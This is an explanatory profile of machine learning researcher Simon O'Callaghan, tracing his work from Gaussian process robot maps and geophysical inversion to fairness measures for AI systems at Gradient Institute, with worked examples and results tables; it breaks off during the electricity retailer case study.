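# Simon O'Callaghan: from robotics and machine learning research to Gradient Institute

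## Who is Simon O'Callaghan, and what posts has he held?

Simon O'Callaghan is a machine learning researcher in Sydney and Head of Technical AI Governance at Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or state directs the use of AI. O'Callaghan came to the field from engineering, having worked on robots at the University of Sydney, then on statistical prediction at NICTA, a government-funded research body, and at Data61, the arm of Australia's national science agency that absorbed NICTA. He wrote almost all of his published work with co-authors.

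### Training and the Australian Centre for Field Robotics

According to his Gradient Institute staff page, *Simon O'Callaghan*, O'Callaghan has a degree in electrical engineering, a PhD in computer science and 15 years of machine learning experience in fields that include robotics, urban planning and geophysics. The page doesn't include dates or the names of his universities. Gradient Institute was already using the same text in December 2024, so subtracting 15 years from today's date wouldn't reliably show when he started.

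O'Callaghan's earliest known affiliation, listed on his 2011 papers, is the Australian Centre for Field Robotics, a research centre within the University of Sydney. Fabio Ramos, a roboticist who was a research fellow there, lists three papers with him from 2010 and 2011, all on how robots can map their surroundings. It is unclear whether O'Callaghan was a doctoral student or an employee in those years. Given the affiliation, he probably did his PhD at Sydney, but the year of the doctorate and the university of his first degree are undocumented.

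The robot maps relied on Gaussian processes, which he kept using for years afterwards. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from scattered data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. For example, it can predict the temperature throughout a valley from measurements at twenty places. The model starts from an assumption about how closely the temperatures at two places should agree, given the distance between them. This assumption is expressed as a formula called the kernel, or covariance function. Close to a thermometer, the model predicts a temperature near the reading, with a narrow margin of error. The margin widens with distance, and far from any thermometer the prediction returns to a general average.

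### NICTA

National ICT Australia (NICTA) did research in information and communications technology, funded by the Australian Government. Robert Williamson, who helped create it and ran it for the first half of 2015, says it grew to 700 people and received more than $600 million. The exact date O'Callaghan joined is unknown, but he was there by February 2014, when a conference paper listed NICTA as his only affiliation. In a letter of recommendation dated 21 October, O'Callaghan (2015) described himself as a senior research engineer in NICTA's Machine Learning Research Group.

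Much of his published work there concerned underground rock. Companies that explore for geothermal energy look for hot granite or hot water under kilometres of crust. Drilling that deep is expensive, so they measure gravity, magnetism and other quantities at the surface and infer what lies below, which geophysicists call an inversion. But many arrangements of rock would produce the same surface readings, and a single best-fitting answer doesn't show the others.

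In *Bayesian Joint Inversions for the Exploration of Earth Resources*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2013) used Gaussian processes to estimate rock properties from several kinds of measurement combined. Their method produced a full range of possible properties, with a probability for each, whereas older methods gave one answer. They tried it on gravity and drill-hole data from South Australia, and on simulations that added magnetic readings, to estimate rock densities.

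Two simplifications kept the mathematics tractable. Rock properties had to vary continuously through space, and the readings had to depend on them linearly. The first rules out sharp geological boundaries. The second suits gravity, where the pull of each block of rock adds to the rest, but it rules out some of the most informative surveys, such as seismic ones. A year later, in *Distributed Bayesian Geophysical Inversions*, McCalman, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2014) dropped both simplifications, which took more computing time. O'Callaghan, Lachlan McCalman and Alistair Reid are the paper's joint first authors.

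The newer program works by large-scale trial and error. It proposes a complete underground world, with layers, granite bodies and properties for each type of rock, and simulates the readings it would produce at the surface. It then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with odds that depend on how well the simulated readings match the real ones and how plausible the world was to begin with. After enough rounds, the share of accepted worlds that have granite at a given spot is the probability of granite there. Because this kind of search easily gets stuck around one explanation, the program runs several at once, some with looser standards of acceptance, and lets them swap places. Gaussian processes kept a smaller role. The team used them to learn how the properties of each rock type vary, based on laboratory tests of drill cores.

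McCalman and colleagues ran three experiments, all on simulated data. In the first, the program had to find granite in an invented landscape modelled on the Cooper Basin in South Australia. After two million rounds, its AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.946, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect classification. The test favoured the program, because the landscape was generated from the same assumptions the program used in its search.

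The second experiment is better evidence for the method. It used magnetotellurics, a survey technique that measures the electrical properties of rock from natural electromagnetic signals. The team placed the bottom of a sedimentary basin at 10 km and put a conductive layer at 2.5 km, which blocks much of the signal from below. A conventional best-fit calculation put the bottom at 3.77 km, but its simulated readings matched the data closely, so an explorer would have had no warning of the error. The probabilistic method gave a very wide range of depths, which correctly reflected the uncertainty, and the range narrowed once the team added a single gravity measurement.

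In the third experiment, the team timed the software on four networked desktop machines. Together they ran it about three times as fast as the best of them alone, and using two threads per machine roughly doubled the speed again. This experiment did not test the paper's larger claim that the algorithm can use hundreds of processors with almost proportional gains in speed.

The wider project ran from 2012 to 2014 with support from the Australian Renewable Energy Agency. It cost $6.6 million, according to *Lachlan McCalman*, a profile published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *A Bayesian Inference Tool for Geophysical Joint Inversions* (Beardsmore, Durrant-Whyte and colleagues, 2016), which O'Callaghan wrote with four others, describes the main result, a three-dimensional map of the probability of meeting granite hotter than 270°C beneath the Moomba region of South Australia.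 The map correlated well with a separate calculation by Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency, though agreement between two models is a weaker check than drilling. NICTA released the software as open source.

In his 2015 letter, O'Callaghan mentions supervising a related project, an algorithm to guide autonomous underwater vehicles as they map seabed habitats. The algorithm uses active sampling, which means it decides where to measure next based on its measurements so far. McCalman and colleagues had proposed the same idea for choosing where to drill.

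O'Callaghan's work reached a much wider public in June 2015, when the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy research body, published *Australia's future workforce*. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, McCalman, O'Callaghan, Reid and Daniel Steinberg wrote its chapter on automation, *The impact of computerisation and automation on future employment*. The chapter applied to Australia a method that Frey and Osborne had devised for the United States, and found that 40 per cent of jobs had a high probability of being susceptible to automation within 10 to 15 years. CEDA's press release, *More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years* (2015), changed this to a "moderate to high likelihood of disappearing", and its headline left out the likelihood. Susceptibility is a much weaker claim, because people may go on doing a job that a machine could do. A web summary of the chapter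 also describes the study as qualitative.

O'Callaghan then returned to Gaussian processes to forecast disease. In *Predicting Spatio–Temporal Propagation of Seasonal Influenza Using Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, Senanayake, O'Callaghan and Ramos (2016) tried to forecast flu across 48 American states and the District of Columbia. Most earlier forecasts had modelled flu over time and ignored geography. The three researchers built a kernel with parts for time, space and the interaction of the two. The time part combined a yearly cycle, a slow drift over many years and short bursts within a season. On national totals from 1972 to 2006, the yearly cycle alone left a mean squared error of 0.0552. Adding the drift cut it to 0.0433, and adding the bursts as well cut it to 0.0167.

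A kernel relates points, but each flu count covered a whole state, so the team represented each state by a grid of points one degree apart and averaged the relation over every pair. They took the idea from the integral kernel, which O'Callaghan and Ramos had used for robot maps in 2011, and replaced its computationally demanding calculation with a simple average.

The two flu datasets were also too large for an ordinary Gaussian process. The computation needed to fit one grows with the cube of the number of data points, so a standard computer can fit one to only about 2,000 points, and the datasets had 19,698 and 89,474. The researchers therefore used an approximation in which a smaller set of points represents the whole dataset, and the model learns from the data in small batches.

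They tested the forecasts on 150 weeks of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches. The figures are mean squared errors averaged over the states, so lower is better.

| Method | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 1 year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Gaussian process model | 0.0043 | 0.0128 | 0.2900 |
| Gaussian process on a subset of the data | 0.0156 | 0.0157 | 0.8642 |
| Nearest-neighbour regression | 0.0068 | 0.0105 | 0.3586 |
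| Polynomial regression | 0.0169 | 0.0211 | 1.6557 |

The new model was the most accurate at one week and at one year. At two weeks it was less accurate than nearest-neighbour regression, a far simpler method that predicts from the most similar past cases. The model also tended to overestimate flu outside the season, and the comparison left out the most recent rival methods. Google's figures were themselves estimates, so a low error means agreement with Google rather than with counts of patients. Unlike nearest-neighbour regression, the model gives a margin of error for each forecast, which a health service would need to plan for a bad season.

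### Data61

In 2015 NICTA merged with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the combined digital research arm became Data61. Williamson, who became Data61's chief scientist, says its analytics program absorbed NICTA's machine learning group and was about three times that group's size.

O'Callaghan stayed through the merger. His influenza paper still lists him at NICTA, but *Learning Highly Dynamic Environments with Stochastic Variational Inference* (Senanayake, O'Callaghan and Ramos, 2017), submitted in September 2016, lists him at Data61. It maps busy road junctions for autonomous vehicles, using the same kind of approximation as the flu study.

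His job title at Data61 and most of his work there are undocumented. McCalman, a NICTA colleague, led a Data61 group called Inference Systems Engineering. Steinberg, another NICTA colleague, describes the inference systems team as applying machine learning to spatial prediction from demographic, environmental and scientific data, including national soil maps. O'Callaghan may have belonged to this team, but no source confirms it. His staff page doesn't link the urban planning work to any employer or project.

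### Gradient Institute

O'Callaghan was at Gradient Institute by January 2020 and was its Head of Technical AI Governance by December 2024. The dates when he joined and took that title are unknown. In late August 2026 he was still on the staff list in Gradient Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* under the same title.

Four of the five people who wrote the 2015 chapter on automation, including O'Callaghan, ended up at Gradient Institute, so his change of employer looks more like part of a group's move than a solitary change of career. The institute's *Our Team* page lists Reid as Head of Research Engineering and McCalman as a co-founder and former chief technology officer. According to his CSIRO staff page, Steinberg moved there from Data61 in 2019 and returned to CSIRO in 2023.

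The institute, a registered charity, dates from 2019. Its foundation members are the University of Sydney and IAG, Australia's largest general insurer. It does research, trains people, advises organisations and makes submissions to government. It describes itself as independent and says "we answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests".

Its income complicates that claim. Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* acknowledges "significant financial grant support" from IAG since the institute was founded. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for a program to help charities use AI responsibly and is paying for a public education initiative that began in January 2026. The federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which the institute has successfully lobbied for a national AI Safety Institute, funded its 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI agents,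 the subject of O'Callaghan's later work. The institute has also advised Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank, since 2021. Its backers and clients therefore include companies that use AI on millions of customers and the charitable arm of a company that builds it.

The institute answers that it sells no AI products, has no shareholders, and can do independent research because of IAG's steady support. This is partly convincing, since a body with grant income can study questions that no client would pay for, and the institute has no product of its own to defend. The argument is less convincing when the institute judges the systems of an organisation that pays it. According to his staff page, O'Callaghan has overseen the assessment of AI systems that affect millions of people, but the page does not identify whose systems they were. The impact report also omits how much each funder and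 client pays, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much losing any one of them would hurt the institute.

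## What did his robotics research achieve?

O'Callaghan helped develop the Gaussian process occupancy map, which gives a robot the probability that any point around it is occupied by something solid, and the uncertainty of that estimate. The main papers date from 2009 to 2014, and he wrote most of them with Fabio Ramos, first at the University of Sydney and then at NICTA. Researchers still build on the idea in 2026, though simpler grid maps remain the usual choice for robots.

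### Occupancy grids

Many mobile robots sense their surroundings with a laser rangefinder, which sends out beams in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. There is a solid surface where the beam stops and empty space along the path to it. If a beam doesn't return, its path was clear as far as the laser can reach.

The usual way to combine thousands of beams is the occupancy grid, the subject of Alberto Elfes's 1989 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. The grid divides space into cells and stores the logarithm of the odds that each cell is occupied. A beam that ends in a cell (a hit) raises this number, and a beam that passes through (a pass) lowers it. *Large-Scale Continuous Occupancy Mapping via Variance-Weighted Submap Joining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability of 0.7 for a hit and 0.4 for a pass. In a conventional grid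 with those values, a hit adds 0.85 to the cell's log-odds and a pass subtracts 0.41. Two hits and a pass make 1.29, a probability of 78 per cent.

Grids are fast because each update is a single addition. But someone has to choose the cell size before mapping begins, and halving it in three dimensions creates eight times as many cells. The grid also treats each cell as independent of its neighbours. Laser beams spread apart with distance, so a far wall may produce hits in only every fourth cell. The cells in between stay unknown, although a person would guess that the wall continues.

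### How the Gaussian process map works

The Gaussian process map replaces the cells with a continuous function. *Contextual occupancy maps incorporating sensor and location uncertainty* (O'Callaghan, Ramos and Durrant-Whyte, 2010) extended an early version to allow for errors in the sensor and in the robot's estimate of its position. Later researchers usually cite the journal article *Gaussian process occupancy maps* (O'Callaghan and Ramos, 2012).

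The training data are points with labels. A hit has the label +1, for occupied, and a point on the clear part of a beam has the label −1, for free. The kernel sets how closely the values at two points should agree. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance σ² is the kernel's value when the two points coincide. The length-scale ℓ controls how quickly that value falls as the distance between them grows, so when ℓ is long, a single hit raises the probability of an obstacle over a wide area.

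To predict the value at a new location x, the computer first works out its kernel value with every training point, which gives a list c. It also needs a table K of the kernel values between all pairs of training points, the list of labels y, and a noise variance s², since some labels will be wrong. The prediction has a mean μ and a variance v:

μ = cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

v = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹c

The identity matrix I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The mean is a weighted sum of the labels, with more weight on nearby points and less on points that duplicate each other. The variance starts at the full signal variance and falls as data accumulate nearby. The labels don't appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on where the robot has looked, not on what it found there.

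The mean can be any number, so it still has to become a probability. *Dense 3-D Mapping with Spatial Correlation via Gaussian Filtering* (2018) describes O'Callaghan's solution as probabilistic least-squares classification. It fits the labels as if they were ordinary measurements, then passes the result through Φ, the S-shaped curve of the cumulative normal distribution:

p = Φ((αμ + β) / √(1 + α²v))

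The numbers α and β set the steepness and position of the curve. The researchers chose them by leaving out each data point in turn and checking how well the others predicted it. *Gaussian Process Occupancy Maps for Dynamic Environments* (O'Callaghan and Ramos, 2014) omits the square root from the denominator, but averaging Φ over a normal distribution produces it.

In a one-dimensional example, the robot has found free space at x = 0 and a hit at x = 1. The length-scale and signal variance are both 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The matrix calculation gives the two points weights of −2.03 and +2.03. The location x = 0.8 has a kernel value of 0.73 with the free point and 0.98 with the hit, so the mean there is 2.03 × (0.98 − 0.73), or about 0.51. The variance is about 0.08. At x = 3, far from both observations, the mean is about 0.25 and the variance is about 0.98, almost the full signal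 variance.

With α = 2 and β = 0, the probability of an obstacle is 0.81 at the first location and 0.59 at the second. If the formula left out the variance, the second would be 0.69, which is too confident for a place two units from the nearest observation. The probability approaches 0.5 further away.

A robot can query such a map at any location and at any level of detail, and the kernel fills the gaps between beams. The variance also shows which areas the robot has not explored. But the map's quality depends on the kernel, because a length-scale that suits a long wall can blur a narrow doorway.

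### Whole beams as single observations

*Continuous Occupancy Mapping with Integral Kernels* (O'Callaghan and Ramos, 2011) treats a whole beam as one observation, which avoids having to sample points along it. A Gaussian process needs points, but the clear part of a beam is a line. Sampling points along that line leaves gaps unless the points are so close together that the dataset becomes huge.

They related a beam to a point by integrating the kernel along the beam, which adds up the point's relation to every place on it. They related two beams by integrating along both. The integral of a Gaussian process also has a normal distribution, so the formulas for the mean and variance still apply. In the one-dimensional example, a beam from 0 to 1 has a kernel value of 0.96 with its midpoint and 0.34 with a point at x = 2.

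The program no longer has to break each beam into points, so it needs less computing to train the model and to make predictions. O'Callaghan and Ramos demonstrated the method on two- and three-dimensional datasets.

Integral kernels reduced the amount of data but did not remove the problem. Le Gentil, Pradalier and Barfoot (2025) point out in *Towards Efficient Occupancy Mapping via Gaussian Process Latent Field Shaping* that each hit still comes with a beam, which doubles the number of observations. The integral is also difficult to derive for many kernels.

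### Maps of moving traffic

These early maps assumed that nothing moves. On a road, an old scan may show a car in a lane that is now empty, and the car may now be hidden behind another vehicle. The 2014 paper addressed this with a kernel that corrects for motion before it compares two observations.

If the laser hit a car two seconds ago in a lane where traffic moves at 2 metres per second, the program shifts that observation four metres along the lane before computing the kernel. The hit then becomes strong evidence about where the car is now and weak evidence about the place it has left.

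This requires a velocity for every location. *Learning Navigational Maps by Observing Human Motion Patterns* (2011), by O'Callaghan, Singh and colleagues, had used a Gaussian process to learn directions of travel from the paths of pedestrians, so that a robot could follow similar routes. For traffic, O'Callaghan and Ramos compared occupancy maps from consecutive scans. A patch that changed from free to occupied meant that something had just arrived there, and the reverse meant that something had just left. The patch's position relative to the nearest object gave the direction of movement, and its width gave the distance. A regression model then estimated the velocity everywhere else.

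Because some of these velocities would be wrong, the researchers held back part of the data to measure the errors. Where the errors were large, they shortened the time over which old observations could influence the map, because a wrong velocity could have made it show a car on an empty stretch of road.

They first tried the method on a simulated T-junction, with cars travelling at 2 metres per second in one lane and 1 metre per second in the other. A laser scanned the scene once a second, and each map used the current scan and the three before it. Over seven time steps, the velocity-field map's AUC ranged from 0.929 to 0.950, compared with 0.774 to 0.885 for a static Gaussian process map. A third map, which used time as an ordinary extra input, scored 0.838 to 0.927. It was a more demanding comparison than the static map, which had no information about when each scan took place, and the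 velocity-field map beat it by 0.02 to 0.11.

In the second test, a small wheeled robot used its laser to record three minutes of traffic at a busy city intersection. The learned velocities showed the traffic lanes clearly, but the estimates were poor in the middle of the junction, because a single average velocity cannot describe a place where some cars turn left and others go straight ahead. The map soon lost earlier observations in that area, and its predictions quickly returned to 0.5.

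Nobody knew the true position of every car at the intersection, so O'Callaghan and Ramos checked the predictions against a map built from the current scan alone, and only where that map had low uncertainty. The test therefore barely measured how well the program predicted cars that were out of sight, which are the hardest cases. The program was also too slow for live use, and they suggested spreading the work over several processor cores.

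### The computing cost and the methods that followed

The main objection to Gaussian process maps is that the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of observations, a problem that also constrained the influenza forecasts. A working robot may collect data for hours, but the simulated laser at the T-junction, which sent out 70 beams a second, would reach the practical limit of about 2,000 observations in less than half a minute.

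Ramos and Ott (2015) offered a solution in *Hilbert maps*, without O'Callaghan's involvement. A Hilbert map describes each location with a fixed list of numbers, called features, that approximate the effect of a kernel. A simple classifier learns how much weight to give each feature and needs to process each measurement only once. The computation needed for an update depends on the number of features and no longer on the length of the robot's journey. However, the original Hilbert map gives no measure of its own uncertainty. Ghaffari Jadidi, Valls Miro and Dissanayake (2017) considered Hilbert maps more scalable but noted that they are an approximation, and continued to work on Gaussian process maps in *Warped Gaussian Processes Occupancy Mapping with Uncertain Inputs*.

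Vido and Ramos (2016) also extended the integral kernel in *From Grids to Continuous Occupancy Maps through Area Kernels*. They grouped the observations into two-dimensional cells and used each cell as one input. Their method produced results comparable to those of earlier Gaussian process maps in a fraction of the time, and it could turn an existing occupancy grid into a continuous map.

O'Callaghan later addressed the computational problem himself, working with Ransalu Senanayake and Ramos. Their 2017 paper on busy road junctions kept the Gaussian process but used the approximation from their influenza study to make it practical to compute. Senanayake and Ramos then developed Bayesian Hilbert maps, which extended Hilbert maps to moving objects.

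### Robot mapping in 2025 and 2026

Grids are still among the most widely adopted maps for mobile robots, according to Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *RICH-SLAM*. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Boundary Map for Large-Scale Occupancy Grid Mapping*, consider them better suited to real-time use than continuous maps. Many three-dimensional systems save memory with an octree, a branching structure that merges neighbouring cells in the same state. Tang and colleagues saved more memory by storing only the boundary of the explored space, and a small drone using their map flew about 1.25 km through a building with several floors. They cite the 2012 Gaussian process method as a prominent alternative, but object that its computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements and that it must store every measurement.

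Neural networks, a newer alternative, can represent a scene as a continuous surface in fine detail, but Zhang and colleagues note that they usually need dense training data.

Le Gentil and colleagues found that older continuous maps can also be less accurate than a grid. In the first of two simulated environments, the average distance between mapped and true walls was 23 mm for a grid, 114 mm for an incremental Gaussian process map and 350 mm for a Bayesian Hilbert map. Both continuous maps marked large unobserved areas as occupied. The comparison is somewhat unfair to all the older methods because they were not designed to reconstruct surfaces. The incremental Gaussian process map took 23.1 seconds to process each scan.

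Their method also uses a Gaussian process, and its average error was only 7 mm. It treats the area within the sensor's view as free from the start, so the only observations it needs are hits. Integral kernels required extra data.

Large maps remain slow to build even with more efficient models. Bai and colleagues used a relevance vector machine, a related method that keeps only the most useful data points. Building a single model from a ten-minute recording of a museum took 6.8 hours on a server. Dividing the museum into eight smaller maps cut this to 1.8 hours. In two simulations, their joined maps were slightly more accurate than those from a comparable grid method, with AUCs of 0.987 and 0.998 against 0.983 and 0.995.

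A Gaussian process seems easier to justify where a sensor gives few, noisy readings. Radar works in bad weather but returns far fewer points than a laser. Zhang and colleagues built a radar map from 256 wave-like functions that approximate a Gaussian process, and kept the uncertainty estimates that the original Hilbert map lacks. Their system located the robot more accurately in six of nine test runs than a similar system that used a conventional discrete map. On a 300-metre underground route, it reduced the position error from 6.64 to 1.79 metres. It did slightly worse in the other three runs.

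Sonar has the same problem underwater. *Towards Versatile Opti-Acoustic Sensor Fusion and Volumetric Mapping for Safe Underwater Navigation* (Collado-Gonzalez, McConnell and Englot, 2026) combines data from two sonars and a camera in a Gaussian process occupancy map. At a murky marina in New York State, the mapping step took about 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.28 for OctoMap, a widely used octree grid. The speed comes from a 2016 method that combines many small Gaussian processes instead of fitting one large one.

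In a tank, where the team knew the true shape of the object, an ordinary Gaussian process map had a precision of 36 per cent, against 35 for OctoMap. Precision rose to 88 per cent when the team replaced the Gaussian process map's single noise variance with a separate one for each measurement, based on how reliable its source was. On a second, more complicated object, precision was 69 per cent for the ordinary Gaussian process map, 64 for OctoMap and 82 for the new version. The team ran the mapping software on a workstation, using recorded data, so these tests did not show that a robot could steer by the maps.

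## How did he come to work on fairness and responsible AI?

By 2019 O'Callaghan was working on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated systems treat different groups of people. Neither Gradient Institute's staff page nor his first papers on the subject explain why he changed fields. Those papers were mathematical and, like his work on robot maps, estimated probabilities from data. He later helped write guidance for the managers and boards of organisations that use AI.

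### Measuring fairness when the output is an amount

His first known research paper at the institute, *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, January 2020), proposed a way to measure the fairness of systems that predict amounts, such as insurance premiums. Most earlier research had dealt with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. These are much easier to check because one can compare the approval rates for men and women.

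When a system decides an amount, such as a credit limit, few customers get exactly the same one, so an auditor has to estimate the whole spread of amounts in each group. Some fairness criteria also require the spread among people with the same true outcome, which may itself be an amount that hardly anyone shares. Comparing averages is simpler, but two groups can have the same average even when the system is accurate for one and erratic for the other.

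Suppose a bank predicts how much each applicant can repay, and later learns the true amount. Sex is the protected attribute, the personal characteristic across which the auditor compares the bank's treatment of people. The paper covers three criteria:

- Independence: the prediction does not depend on sex, so men and women get the same spread of predictions.
- Separation: among people with the same true amount, the prediction does not depend on sex. A woman who can repay $20,000 is as likely as a man who can repay $20,000 to get a prediction of only $15,000.
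- Sufficiency: among people with the same prediction, the true amount does not depend on sex. A prediction of $20,000 is equally good evidence about a man and a woman.

These criteria can conflict. If men can repay more on average, perhaps because they earn more, accurate predictions will fail independence. If the bank adjusts the predictions to satisfy independence, they will normally fail the other two criteria.

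To avoid estimating the spread of amounts directly, the researchers trained a second program, a classifier, to guess each applicant's sex from the bank's prediction. If the predictions are independent of sex, the classifier can do no better than someone who knows only the proportion of men among the applicants. Bayes' theorem converts its guesses into a density ratio:

P(S | A = 1) / P(S | A = 0) = [P(A = 1 | S) / P(A = 0 | S)] × [P(A = 0) / P(A = 1)]

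Here S is the bank's prediction, and A is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The left side is how many times as common a given prediction is among men as among women. We can calculate the right side from only the classifier's output and a count of each group. For example, if there are equal numbers of men and women, and the classifier gives a 0.6 probability that an applicant with a prediction of $30,000 is a man, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, so that prediction is 1.5 times as common among men. The measure is the average ratio over all applicants, and 1 is perfectly fair.

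Testing each of the other two criteria requires comparing two classifiers that guess sex. For separation, one classifier uses the true amount alone and the other uses both the true amount and the prediction. If the second does no better, the prediction adds no information about sex and separation holds. For sufficiency, the first classifier uses the prediction alone, and the criterion holds if adding the true amount doesn't improve the guesses.

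The density ratio has no upper limit, and a single person with an extreme value can dominate the average. It is also awkward for attributes with more than two categories, because each pair of groups needs its own ratio. The researchers therefore offered a second measure, normalised mutual information. Mutual information, I(S; A), is the amount by which the prediction reduces uncertainty about a person's group. They estimated it from the classifier:

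I(S; A) ≈ (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / P(aᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n people. For each person, ρ is the probability the classifier assigns to their real group, and P is that group's share of the population. Dividing the result by the entropy of A, the uncertainty before anyone sees the prediction, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the prediction contains no information about the group, and at 1 it reveals the group completely.

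The score does not rise in proportion to the classifier's accuracy. With two equal groups, a classifier that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.03. If both figures are 90 per cent, it scores 0.53.

An auditor can use either measure without access to the system's inner workings, and can even apply it to decisions made by people. But the auditor needs a record of each person's protected attribute.

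### How well the measures work

In their first test, the researchers simulated 1,000 people in two groups. They made mock predictions by adding random errors to the true values, and then introduced a different kind of unfairness in each of three further cases. The table gives the normalised mutual information.

| Simulated case | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair predictions | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
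| One group's predictions shifted | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| One group's true values shifted | about 0 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Predictions vary more in one group | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

In the third case, a company that checked only independence would find nothing wrong, although its predictions ignored a real difference between the groups. Comparing averages can miss the kind of unfairness in the fourth case.

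The second test used the Communities and Crime dataset, which has census data and reported violent crimes for 1,994 communities in the United States. The protected group was communities where more than half the population identified as Black. The researchers trained a simple model to predict crime, with an adjustable penalty for predictions that differed by race between communities with the same recorded crime rate.

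When the penalty was small, the model overestimated crime in Black communities compared with other communities with the same recorded crime rate, so it failed separation, though it almost satisfied sufficiency. A larger penalty improved separation and independence, but the model became less accurate and no longer satisfied sufficiency. The test also exposed a weakness in the density ratio, which indicated separation at a lower penalty than mutual information did. The researchers found that unfairness to one group could cancel out unfairness to the other in the average.

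The results also depend on the choice of classifier. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) ranked 22 prediction models by fairness on three datasets, using a different classifier each time. They then calculated how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

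Three forms of logistic regression agreed well, with correlations of 0.87 to 1. More flexible classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries between groups, often disagreed with them. For independence, one flexible classifier's correlation with ordinary logistic regression was 0.84 on law school data, 0.11 on the crime data and −0.49 on insurance data. Two auditors could therefore use the same method on the same models and disagree about which was fairest.

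Extreme probabilities are part of the cause. With groups of equal size, if a classifier's probability for one person rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, that person's ratio rises from 999 to 9,999. On the crime data, one model had an average ratio of 79.78. When Almajed and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99, the average fell to 8.19, and with a cap of 0.9 it fell to 0.94, which looks almost perfectly fair. Capping made the classifiers agree more closely on simulated data, but not reliably on real data.

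Steinberg and colleagues had warned about extreme values in 2020 and said the method needed accurate, flexible classifiers. They also noted that when a classifier predicts poorly, it is hard to tell whether the system is fair or the classifier is bad. They found mutual information more robust, but the 2025 experiments tested only density ratios. The logarithm in mutual information reduces the effect of extreme probabilities, but it does not help when a classifier is too simple to detect a difference between the groups. Such a classifier will make an unfair system look fair on either measure.

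Almajed and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true ratios. Logistic regression ranked the simulated datasets almost correctly, with correlations of at least 0.96. The worst flexible classifier's correlation fell to −0.21 when the groups were furthest apart. This is weak evidence for using logistic regression in practice, because the two groups had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, which suit logistic regression.

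### Training a fairer model

A month after the first paper, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, used the measures to reduce unfairness. O'Callaghan is the third of the paper's six authors. Their program trains a model to minimise a total of three parts:

prediction error + λ × size of the model's weights + γ × unfairness

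The second part is a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise. The third is based on mutual information, and γ sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

The unfairness term depends on a classifier that must be retrained every time the model changes. That would usually mean running a long calculation inside every step of another long calculation. The team instead used a form of least-squares classification, which retrains the classifier with a single matrix calculation. O'Callaghan had also used least-squares classification for his occupancy maps.

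The better version of the program achieved about the same balance of accuracy and fairness as an established method on the crime data and the records of 5,000 law students. Its running time grew in proportion to the amount of data, while the established method's grew with the square of that amount. A version with a simpler classifier did badly on the crime data because it could not estimate the unfairness properly. The comparison covered only independence and separation because the ordinary models already satisfied sufficiency.

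Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, later compared this approach with their own simpler method, which directly limits how much of the variation in predictions comes from protected attributes. Their method had lower prediction errors on all three datasets they could use, at least under strict fairness limits. But they had to write their own version of the 2020 program, and they measured fairness by the quantity their method was designed to control.

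### The Human Rights Commission's electricity retailer

O'Callaghan's next work on fairness was for businesses. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020) showed how an electricity retailer could discriminate without intending to. The Australian Human Rights Commission published the paper in November 2020, with Gradient Institute, Data61 and two consumer organisations as partners. Gradient Institute led the technical work. O'Callaghan is the second of the paper's seven authors, who also include Edward Santow, then the Human Rights Commissioner.

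The imaginary retailer uses logistic regression to predict which applicants will be profitable, and offers those people a competitive contract. The team trained the system on simulated customers, usually 10,000, which protected real people's privacy and let the team introduce one source of bias at a time. They did not suggest that real retailers behave this way.

Because the retailer makes a yes-or-no decision, the researchers could measure fairness with simple rates. They compared the groups on the share of people the system selected (independence), the share of profitable people it selected (separation), and the share of selected people who were profitable (sufficiency). The table shows the system's accuracy for the disadvantaged group before and after the remedy.

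| Source of bias | Disadvantaged group | Remedy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real inequality in income | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Lower the threshold for an offer | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Outdated data | Women | Retrain on current data | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Prejudice in past records | South-east Asian Australians | Remove the bias from the records | 0.93 | 0.94 |
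| Too few examples | People under 25 | Collect more data | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| No information about age | People under 25 | Give the system the person's age | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In the first case, the data and the model were accurate, but the system still selected fewer Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people because of their lower average income. The lower threshold evened out the selection rates. With it, the company also made offers to more people who were unlikely to be profitable, and the researchers said it would probably have to cancel some of their debts.

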